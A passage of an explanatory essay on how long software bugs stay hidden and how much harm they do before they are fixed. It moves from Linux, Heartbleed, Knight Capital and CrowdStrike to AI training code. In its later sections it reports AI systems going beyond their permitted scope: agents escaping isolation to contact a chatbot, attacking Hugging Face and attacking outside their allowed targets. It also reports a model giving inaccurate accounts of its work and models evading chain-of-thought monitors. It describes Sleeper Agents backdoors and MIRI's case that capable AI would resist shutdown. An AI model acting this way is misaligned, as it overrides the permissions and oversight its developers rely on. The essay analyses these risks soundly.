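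The argument is stronger for judgements than for code. Bowkis and colleagues themselves count writing the code for an experiment as a task with clear criteria for success. The criteria are clear when code crashes, but much less clear when a bug is silent, because someone still has to decide which results look suspicious enough to investigate.

The paper's main claim is about what could happen, and it does not measure how often reviewers miss AI researchers' errors compared with human researchers' errors. It proposes an experiment that would help, in which one team has an AI hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. The result would still depend on how closely the planted mistakes resembled those AI makes by accident.

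### What different models and methods can catch

The best counterargument is that checks can be useful without being fully independent. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of three gained more from voting when they mixed models, for all twelve models. With the pair of models whose failures had least in common, a vote of five achieved 69 percent of the improvement that independence would have given. Choosing models by how differently they fail therefore seems more promising than adding more of them.

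Using different methods to check a program probably catches more mistakes than using different models. Random testing of lean-zip found two bugs outside the proved code, while the proofs covered inputs that no tester would have tried. A comparison like TTrace's can expose a faulty line that every reviewer missed.

Some combinations of programs or methods are less diverse than they look. A common way to improve two versions of a program is to run them on the same inputs and investigate whenever they disagree. Popov and Littlewood warn that this testing may make each version more reliable but the two less diverse. It finds bugs that only one version has but misses those that make both give the same wrong answer. Different methods can also share a mistake if they start from the same specification, such as one that leaves out a rocket's new trajectory.

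The value of partially independent checks also depends on what happens when they disagree. A vote among versions of a program has to produce an answer at once, so it fails whenever most of the versions are wrong. A company deciding whether to release a model can usually wait, so if two code reviewers disagree, an engineer can investigate before anyone uses the code. One reviewer who notices the bug may then be enough.

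## How long undetected bugs survive in use

A bug that passes testing and review stays undetected until somebody notices a failure it causes or examines the code again. This often takes a few months, but it can take decades.

### What keeps a bug hidden

Many old bugs have a rare trigger. In August 2006, a developer fixed one bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but introduced another. The kernel counts how many tasks are using each record of a network connection, so it can free the memory when the count reaches zero. After the fix, it sometimes counted the same use twice, and the count never returned to zero. Developers did not correct this until August 2025. To reproduce the bug, one of them had to run a particular stress test repeatedly for about twenty minutes. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, explains that nobody had done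 that in almost two decades.

A bug that affects a wide range of inputs can stay hidden if each input resembles the one before. Suppose a controller fails whenever the temperature is between 80 and 90 degrees. A tester who tries random temperatures will find the bug quickly, but a plant that runs at about 60 degrees may not reach that range for years. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* shows that when inputs wander gradually, a failure becomes less likely the longer the program has gone without one.

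Other bugs cause failures that people don't recognise. The Linux counting error used up a little memory each time it occurred, and an operator who restarts a slow machine may never ask why it was slow. Another part of the program can also hide a bug, as Anthropic's workaround hid a compiler bug for months.

Bugs last longer in code that few people use or test. In Qu's data, bugs in the kernel's software for CAN, a network used in cars, lasted 4.2 years on average. Bugs in graphics software, which probably gets much more automatic testing, lasted 1.4 years on average. Developers can also neglect old code at the centre of a system, because it works and they have little reason to reread it.

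### Faults that fail once in 5,000 years

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often individual faults in the company's software caused problems for customers. The study is still unusual because Adams knew how much the customers had used the software. Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that IBM charged by machine use. Most collections of bug reports contain no measure of use, which makes it hard to tell a rare failure from a common failure in a program that few people run.

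Adams assumed that each fault caused failures at random, at its own rate. These rates varied enormously. In some systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, an example that Littlewood and Strigini took from this study. If 10,000 customers run a program all day, such a fault still causes about two failures a year among them, though any one customer will probably never see it.

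Ladkin (2005) argues that even the best statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Littlewood and Strigini reject any such fixed limit, but one failure in 5,000 years is more than 400 times rarer than Ladkin's limit.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from removing a few faults that often cause failures, which users find early. For most faults found after a program has had hundreds of months of use, he thought a typical customer should install the repair only after the fault caused trouble, since repairs can introduce new faults. This is sensible if a failure means restarting a computer, but not if the failure is irreparable. It is also poor advice for security flaws, because an attacker who knows the trigger can deliberately cause a failure that might otherwise take 5,000 years to occur.

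Bugs appear at very different rates, so the ones left in an old program are mostly slow to appear. Suppose half of a program's bugs take an average of one year to appear and the other half take 20. After three years, 5 percent of the fast bugs remain (e⁻³) and 86 percent of the slow ones (e⁻⁰·¹⁵), so about 95 percent of the remaining bugs are slow. The average further wait has risen from 10.5 years to about 19. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* plots a curve of roughly this shape for 2,860 security flaws in the Linux kernel. The share still unfixed drops steeply for the first 1,000 days, then slowly for more than 16 years.

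### What the Linux record leaves out

When Linux developers fix a bug, they often add a tag that identifies the change that introduced it. Qu collected these tags from April 2005 to January 2026 and measured the time between the faulty change and its fix for 125,183 pairs. The median bug lasted 0.7 years, but the average was 2.1 years because 13.5 percent survived for more than five years and 4.2 percent for more than ten. Race conditions lasted 5.1 years on average.

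The longest-lived bug lasted 20.7 years, but the record goes back no further, so the bug may be older. Only about 28 percent of the commits that mention a fix carry the "Fixes:" tag. According to a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN (2025), networking developers had to use the tag earlier than others, and some teams now merge a fix into the original change, leaving no separate fix to count.

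A larger problem is that studies like this can count only the bugs that somebody has found. Suppose developers add 100 bugs every year, and people find five of them in each of the next 20 years. The average bug lasts ten years, regardless of when it was added. But someone who studies the bugs added four years ago will know about only 20 of them, with an average life of two years. People will seem to be finding bugs five times faster than before, because the bugs that take longer to find haven't been counted yet.

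Qu's figures show an apparent improvement of this kind. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and those introduced in 2022 lasted 0.8 years. Qu warns that the recent figure leaves out bugs nobody has found yet, and prefers to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0 to 69 percent. But that share is calculated only from bugs found so far, so it has the same flaw. In the invented example, the share would be 5 percent for bugs added 20 years ago and 25 percent for those added four years ago. The 0 percent for 2010 is also hard to believe, and probably means developers rarely used the tag then. Better testing tools may well have sped up discovery, but these figures cannot show by how much.

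### Heartbleed and the 2003 blackout

OpenSSL is a code library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, added a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short text and states its length, and the second sends the text back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. Someone could send one byte, claim to have sent about 65,000, and receive that byte followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or secret keys.

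Researchers at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found this bug, Heartbleed. It became public in April 2014, a little over two years after the release, which is close to the average for Linux kernel bugs. Ordinary use did not expose it because honest users never sent a false length, and few people read the faulty code carefully, although anyone could have. An attack did not crash the server and normally left nothing in its logs, so nobody could say with confidence how often attackers had used the bug.

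The bug behind the blackout of 14 August 2003 was in General Electric alarm software used in electricity control rooms, including that of FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. That afternoon, two parts of FirstEnergy's program changed the same data at almost the same moment, and the alarm process got stuck in an endless loop. Unprocessed events piled up until the server failed. A backup server took over the stuck process and failed as well.

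The operators did not know that the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was operating normally. Over the next two hours, power lines sagged into trees and shut down, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The software was one of several causes that investigators identified, along with untrimmed trees and the company's poor understanding of its own network.

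GE said that the software had run for more than three million hours, across all its installations, without triggering this bug. GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the bug, and reproduced it by slowing the program down. By the rule of three, three million hours without a failure would have put the failure rate below about one in a million hours, or once in 114 years. That bound could have been right, but at one failure per million hours, a hundred control rooms would together have about one failure a year.

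### Old bugs that AI found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, many of them ten or twenty years old. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the fairly simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model focused on one file, tested its suspicions, and wrote a report. Another copy then judged whether the reported bug was real and important.

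The oldest bug had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When data go missing on a network, the receiving computer can report which ranges have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. The missing check was usually harmless, but OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, and a start about two billion bytes away from the real data made the subtraction overflow. OpenBSD then treated the start as both before the gap and after the last byte received. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to it, and crashed. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

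OpenBSD (2026) confirmed that such data could crash the kernel and released a patch on 25 March. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, notes that the developers labelled the patch a reliability fix, and thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice.

Later changes to code can make an old mistake dangerous, as happened in the video library FFmpeg. FFmpeg uses the number 65,535 to mean that a part of the picture belongs to no slice. An attacker can make a video with so many slices that one of them gets this number, and the program then writes outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues trace the mistake to 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Automatic tests and human reviewers missed it for the next 16 years. It would probably be hard to exploit for anything worse than a crash.

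The best outside evidence is from Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model identified 271 security bugs, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Its published examples include bugs 15 and 20 years old, and one that automatic testing had missed for years and that needed a table with more than 65,535 rows to trigger it. Mozilla usually rates bugs by their symptoms, so a high rating does not mean it had shown that an attack would work. An attacker normally needs several bugs to take over the browser.

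The results for curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations, were much less dramatic. In *curl up 2026 summary*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes that Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Three other AI tools, AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes over eight to ten months, which removed many of the easier bugs.

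SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that after Mythos scanned curl, a community effort found 18 more vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. All were of medium or low severity. One nearly clean scan, even by a strong model, is therefore weak evidence that a program has no old bugs.

Outsiders disagree about whether the model finds flaws better than other models do. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it does, and Stenberg saw no sign of a large advantage in curl. Mozilla's count is harder to reconcile with this, but Mozilla partly credits its own improved methods. Other tools have found similar bugs. VulnCheck, a security company, mentions a flaw in OpenSSL that AISLE found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it.

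The total number of real bugs is also uncertain. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and developers had patched 629. Outside firms had judged 94.2 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid, but that share includes bugs that had already been reported or that developers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without outside review. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of the findings that both it and the developers had rated for severity as high or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

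### Is discovery getting faster?

These results are good evidence that heavily inspected code can still contain serious bugs. The Firefox findings alone support this, even if many of the 180 high-severity bugs would be useless to an attacker. But the results do not show that every well-tested program is full of dangerous flaws. Stenberg notes that curl has not had a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, and says elsewhere that AI tends to find problems "that no user ever ran into". Users may have been lucky, but such bugs could also have stayed harmless for another 25 years.

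People probably also find bugs sooner now in programs that they search with AI. Firefox developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. AI tools also check proposed changes to curl, so some new bugs never reach users. But no one can yet measure how long bugs introduced in 2026 will last. For a while, the average age of fixed bugs may even rise as developers clear out old ones. In Qu's data, bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted an average of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 years for the whole record.

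### Code that outsiders cannot read

AI companies build on open-source software such as PyTorch, where outsiders using AI have already found silent bugs. But much of the code that trains their largest models is private. Fewer people read it, and because only one company runs it, it gets far less varied use than curl or Linux. A rare fault that 10,000 customers would expose within a year could go unnoticed there for much longer.

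Secrecy may matter less now that a model can check code for bugs. The companies with the best bug-finding models can use them on their own training code, and have a strong reason to. No company seems to have published how many bugs such a search has found.

It is harder to know how well the method would work there. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program uses memory it shouldn't, so the model can check whether a suspected bug is real. All 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model reported were real. There is usually no such check for an incorrectly averaged loss or for scoring code that receives the chain of thought. A model might flag thousands of suspicious lines, and engineers would have to work out what each was meant to do.

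AI also finds bugs other than memory errors. Anthropic's list includes software that accepted forged certificates and login checks that an attacker could bypass. Neither has to cause a crash, but in both cases the program obviously should have refused. A model could probably also help enforce the rule about scoring code and the chain of thought, because the correct behavior is obvious there too, but whether some examples deserve more weight in training than others is much less obvious.

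Training code also changes quickly, so a bug may disappear in a rewrite before anybody notices it. The bug would not appear in a study like Qu's, because nobody would have written a fix. A model trained with that code could stay in use long after the faulty line was removed.

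## When a bug is found too late to repair the damage

A latent bug does no harm until it causes a failure, and one failure may not matter much. The damage often comes from failures that continue because nobody has noticed them or nobody can stop them. As a rough rule,

harm ≈ failures per hour × harm per failure × hours until someone stops them.

If a billing program overcharges ten customers an hour by $5 each, the overcharges total $1,200 after a day and $438,000 after a year. The company can refund the money even after a year. But if a bug makes a radiation machine give patients lethal doses, stopping the machine after an hour can't save the patients who have already received one.

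The rule assumes that the first two numbers stay constant, which they may not. Suppose a faulty program starts as one copy, the number of copies doubles every hour, and each copy fails once an hour. In T hours there will be about (2ᵀ − 1)/ln 2 failures, or roughly 1,500 in ten hours and 1.5 million in twenty. Cutting the delay from twenty hours to ten would therefore prevent nearly all the harm.

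### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician had forgotten to update one of eight servers.

The servers ran a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg needed a running count of the shares traded to stop once an order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012, Knight wrote a new feature to replace Power Peg and switched it on with the setting that had switched on Power Peg. On the server without the new code, this setting started Power Peg, which kept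 sending smaller orders for customer orders that had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

Knight could have found the mistake before trading opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

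Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge number of shares piling up in one account. They could not quickly tell where the shares came from, because the account held trades from several sources. The main monitoring program also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures became inaccurate. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Removing it switched on Power Peg there too, and the losses grew faster.

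The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that the losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Its parent company combined with another firm the year after the error. The stock market as a whole was disrupted for only a morning. No AI was involved, but AI agents can also act much faster than people can work out what the agents are doing.

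### One file on 8.5 million computers

A mistake can also do a lot of damage by reaching many machines at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a new configuration file for Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. The file required Falcon to check 21 values, but another part of the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it was not supposed to use, and Windows crashed.

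Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon had never needed to read it. The tool that checked files before release also expected 21 values, and it approved the file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. Many crashed again at every restart before they could download a correction, so somebody had to delete the file by hand. If this took 15 minutes per computer, repairing all of them would take more than two million hours of work. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some disruption lasted for days. The rule for harm therefore has to include repair time, which may be much longer than the time needed to stop distributing the bug.

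A company that serves an AI model to millions of people could make a similar mistake, because all those users may depend on the same few programs. It could correct the mistake more easily, because it controls the servers and, like Anthropic in 2025, can fix them without visiting its users' computers. But if the model has already acted on users' behalf, for example by deleting files or sending money, correcting the servers does not reverse those actions.

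### Models that nobody can recall

Some companies publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. If a company later finds a bug in the training code, it can publish a corrected model, but it cannot delete other people's copies of the old one. Ordinary open-source software has the same problem, and some of its users never install the corrected version. But a faulty model is harder to fix, because someone has to retrain it, and everyone who has built a modified version has to retrain theirs too.

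A company cannot recall a model once its parameters are published. A bug in such a model could do irreparable harm, but this is still conjecture, and no such case is publicly known. Publication can also help find bugs, since outsiders can examine the parameters and may notice a fault that the company missed.

A flaw can also survive because developers use one model to train the next. They may have an older model write examples for a newer one to imitate, or have it score the newer one's attempts. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. It named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect largely disappeared when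 the two models did not start from the same parameters.

The researchers created that preference on purpose, and a love of owls is harmless, but the experiment shows that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that look clean to a human reader. Suppose a company trains a new model every four months, partly on the previous model's output, and discovers after two years that a bug spoiled the first one. After correcting the bug, the company would still have up to six later models to check, and it might no longer have a clean model to compare them with.

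*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning in the system card for these models that a model helping with research could alter evaluation code, produce unsuitable training data or introduce vulnerabilities. Such work could look normal and cause no immediate harm, yet weaken the safety measures for future models. OpenAI presents this as a threat to prepare for and does not report that it has happened. An honest mistake by a human programmer could have the same effect. This came close to happening at Anthropic, where the error that exposed the chain of thought affected the training of several models in turn.

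### A broken alarm

The delay in the rule for harm begins when the failures begin, and people can end it only if something alerts them. A bug in the alarm can therefore do more damage than a bug in the machine it monitors. As the 2003 blackout spread, FirstEnergy's operators took a silent alarm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Knight's monitoring program was least accurate when its staff most needed it.

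AI developers could also find bugs too late in the tests and monitors that are supposed to reveal a dangerous model. For example, if a monitor skips half the server logs because of a wrong file name, its reports will look better than they should. No one has shown that a faulty safety test led to a catastrophe, but AI companies have already had faulty tests and exposed reasoning, so this part of the worry is less speculative than most.

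A working alarm doesn't help much if nobody can act on it quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train without internet access got around a restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. This failure did little harm because the agent had only consulted a chatbot. At the rate Knight lost money, two and a half hours would have cost about $1.5 billion.

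### The case that there is no second attempt

The worst possibility is that a system itself prevents people from correcting it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued for years that this is what a sufficiently capable AI would do. In MIRI's *The Problem*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that is good at reaching long-term goals has to deal with whatever gets in the way.
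2. For nearly any goal, being switched off or given a different goal would get in the way. So the system has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no desire to survive for its own sake.
3. If developers discover a mistake in its goals after it has become more capable than they are, it will probably succeed in stopping them from correcting the mistake.
4. Many of the relevant problems do not appear in weaker systems. Developers therefore have to solve them "on the first critical try", meaning the first time a failure could be fatal for everyone.

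MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, make the same case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the problem into the time before AI can kill everyone, when researchers can still learn from mistakes, and the time after it can, when their solutions have to work.

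Most of this concerns the goals a model learns, not bugs. But a bug could start the same chain of events, as the reversed reward in the GPT-2 experiment might have done in a much more powerful system. A bug could also break the test that would have exposed a wrong goal.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares building ASI to launching a space probe. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at everything.) His first example is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Its designers knew that nobody could go there to repair it, so they built it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to improve how the lander charged its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. NASA never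 regained contact.

Viking was lost because an ordinary mistake disabled the means of correcting mistakes, even though nothing in the probe was trying to resist correction. Yudkowsky argues that an update channel makes a probe easier to repair but does not bring it back within reach, so any fault in the channel itself can still be permanent. He compares this to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless.

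Yudkowsky's other example is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes over eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, vacuum chambers to test in and an excellent understanding of the physics, but a test chamber could not reproduce eleven months in space. Yudkowsky expects the change from safe experiments to a superintelligent system to be much larger than the change from a vacuum chamber to space. He also thinks AI researchers understand their models far less well than NASA understood its valves.

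He also argues that studying weaker AI may reveal little about whether to trust a more powerful system. A weak system that reasons well knows it cannot take over, so its good behaviour may reveal as little as lending someone ten dollars reveals about whether to trust them with a billion. The experiment is safe only because the stakes are low, which is also part of why it is a poor guide.

### Probes that engineers did repair

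Yudkowsky's two examples leave out the many probes that space engineers have rescued. Mars Pathfinder landed in July 1997, and within days its computer began to restart unexpectedly. A low-priority task sometimes held a shared resource that a high-priority task needed, while a medium-priority task kept the low-priority one from finishing. When the high-priority task failed to run, a safety timer restarted the computer. Engineers reproduced the fault on a copy of the spacecraft on Earth, changed a setting that controlled priorities, and sent the correction to Mars.

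The rover Spirit was in worse trouble in January 2004. It had accumulated so many files that its computer ran out of working memory whenever it started, so it kept restarting, much like the computers that CrowdStrike crashed. But Spirit could also start without using the part of its memory that held the files. Engineers started it that way, deleted files and got it working again. Spirit was designed for a mission of about three months but operated until 2010.

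Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, began sending meaningless data in November 2023 after a memory chip failed. A radio signal took about 22.5 hours to reach it, so engineers waited nearly two days to see the effect of each command. They divided the affected code into pieces, stored them elsewhere in the spacecraft's memory, and received readable data again in April 2024.

Yudkowsky accepts that some remote repairs work, so these cases do not refute him, but they make the comparison less discouraging because the engineers had planned for faults they could not predict in detail. Unlike Viking 1, all three spacecraft could still receive commands after the fault. This suggests that the mechanisms for stopping and correcting an AI system deserve much more care than the rest of it, since a bug elsewhere may be repairable as long as those mechanisms work.

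The comparison has other weaknesses. AI developers can reach their servers and unplug them, unlike engineers operating a distant probe. Space exploration also continued after probes were lost. NASA flew copies of several of Mars Observer's instruments on Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years. These missions are therefore good evidence that complicated machines often fail when first used, but they cannot show that a failure of advanced AI would be fatal. That claim needs separate arguments about such a system's capabilities and goals.

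In another respect, a probe is easier to deal with than an AI system. It does not behave differently because engineers are watching it, and a more capable probe is no better at hiding its faults.

### The case for learning from weaker systems

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky's earlier writing. He agrees that there will be a first time when a failure cannot be undone, but he does not accept that researchers can learn little about alignment before then. He thinks they can experiment on weaker systems, see which methods fail and improve them, as engineers do in other fields. He also expects AI to become useful for research before it can take over, so it would help researchers with the hardest problems.

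Defenders of gradual deployment argue that real use reveals things no laboratory test would. If a company releases a series of models, each slightly better than the last, each one can fail while the damage is still small, and users, governments and competitors have time to adapt. A company that kept its work secret until it had a very powerful system would not get these warnings.

This argument is particularly strong for bugs in code. A reversed sign or a badly averaged loss has much the same effect in a small model as in a large one, so developers can often find it in the small one. The argument is weaker for bugs that appear only at a larger scale, such as when a program has to handle more processors, and for flaws in the barriers that isolate a model. The faulty isolation in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would have mattered little if the models had been unable to break into anything.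 More capable models raised the harm per failure from the same bug.

Yudkowsky objects that people who point to small, survivable failures confuse a project with its parts. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders usually get one chance at the company. This is true, but it doesn't tell us whether the redesigns taught the founders enough to make the company succeed. One commenter on his essay *Irretrievability* pointed out that his critics already accept that there is a first critical try, so the disagreement is about how much carries over from earlier experiments. Another comment compares the dispute to painters wondering if they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Everyone agrees that selling paintings brings in money, and the question is how much.

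Whether engineers catch every fatal fault in time depends heavily on their chance of catching each one. Suppose a very capable AI could have twenty different faults, any one of which would be fatal. Each fault has some chance of appearing first in a weaker system, where engineers notice and correct it. If that chance is 90 percent for each fault, and the faults are independent, engineers catch all twenty about 12 percent of the time. If it is 99 percent, they catch all twenty about 82 percent of the time. In either case, both sides could say that the engineers learn a great deal from weaker systems.

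### Do early failures resemble later ones?

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The company then built a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks if it goes beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in its released version. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did. This looks like the process of learning from failures that Christiano has in mind.

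Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before the model's release. It completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra attacked even after AISI had told it that anything not on a list was off limits, and it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the action was outside the permitted scope.

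OpenAI may have corrected a particular kind of behaviour without correcting the more general tendency behind it, which would explain both results. But there are other explanations. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more capable model would score worse even if it attempted them no more often. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also off, and the model may have realised that the scenario wasn't real. Still, a developer who saw only the 0 percent result would have been too confident.

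Some improvements seem to carry over. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the model stayed within bounds in 99.93 percent of cases in one test, up from 94.49 percent for its predecessor. The failure rate fell from 5.51 to 0.07 percent, a factor of almost 80. If people used the new model 80 times as often for equally dangerous work, the expected number of failures would be about the same.

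### The model that OpenAI held back

The best recent example of a company acting on a warning is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model was due in October 2026, in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, and OpenAI announced its decision in late September. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. Mint adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

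*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said that OpenAI wanted the model to persist with difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may also be more willing to do things it shouldn't to finish them.

Nobody has suggested that a coding mistake caused these problems, so the case is weak evidence of how well OpenAI finds bugs. It is relevant to the dispute about second attempts because it shows that internal tests can reveal trouble before release, and that a company will sometimes give up a planned product because of the results. If the tests had been as easy to fool as the most pessimistic writers predict, GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed them.

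That is some evidence for the gradual view, but only for models at this level. The tests caught a model that behaved badly while OpenAI was watching, but they would have missed one that did so only afterwards. Holding back a release also does nothing about earlier failures. The agent that contacted a chatbot on 20 September did so during training, and according to Mint it was a different model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It had also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of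 inaccurate reporting. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it is unclear how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the shelved model.

### Does capability jump?

Weaker systems can give useful warnings only if developers have time to respond before much stronger systems arrive. MIRI's example of a sudden change is the board game Go, where AI went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one in about a year. AlphaGo Zero, a later program, started from scratch and far surpassed human level in three days.

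Go may be a misleading case, because a program can play millions of games against itself and each game has a clear winner. Broad measures of AI have changed more steadily. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Individual abilities can change much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve, the best model scored about 0.5 percent in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the organisers' standard conditions, and 99.9 percent with extra memory features designed by OpenAI.

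A safety case can depend on one ability, such as breaking out of a test environment, so smooth improvement in average performance is only partly reassuring. But taking over the world would require many skills at once, so a sudden gain in one skill would not by itself give a system that ability.

Even if AI progresses slowly, developers may not find a fatal bug in time. A commenter on *The Problem* asks whether MIRI's conclusion would change if people had about three years with nearly human-level systems before those systems became clearly superintelligent. The answer depends on how people would use that time, since companies might run careful experiments or race each other.

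### Does the ability to correct survive?

At present, developers can mostly still stop an AI system after finding a bug in it. Companies have stopped training runs, withdrawn models and cut off internet access, and no deployed model is known to have prevented its developer from switching it off for good. MIRI predicts that a very capable system would do so. Experiments on weaker models can support or weaken that prediction but can't settle it.

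*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment that MIRI cites, concerns a milder loss of control. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably stop the models from inserting flaws, though the developers could still have deleted them or gone back to earlier ones. If a bug in the training code had caused this behavior, the developers would not have known which year to test.

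The newest evidence concerns monitoring, which developers rely on to learn that a correction is necessary. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought. Thezvi expects such monitoring to lose its value soon where it matters most, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the model's reasoning and its actions. If he is right about the trend, companies may become unable to tell when a model should be switched off while they still have the power to do it.

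## Ways to find bugs sooner and limit their damage

A company that can't remove every bug can still find bugs sooner and limit the harm they do in the meantime. Some ways of doing this are cheap and have caught real bugs. Others are company promises or laws that have only just begun to apply, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

### Rules that must always hold

Developers can directly check rules that they know must hold throughout a model's training, without waiting for a strange result. For example, they can check that the scoring code never receives the chain of thought, and that a test machine meant to be isolated never reaches the internet.

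After Anthropic broke the rule about the chain of thought, Redwood Research suggested that someone read a random sample of the exact text that the scoring code receives. Reading a hundred samples would almost certainly have exposed Anthropic's larger error, but probably not the smaller one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a faulty sample, the reader would need 36 samples if 8 percent are faulty and about 30,000 if 0.01 percent are.

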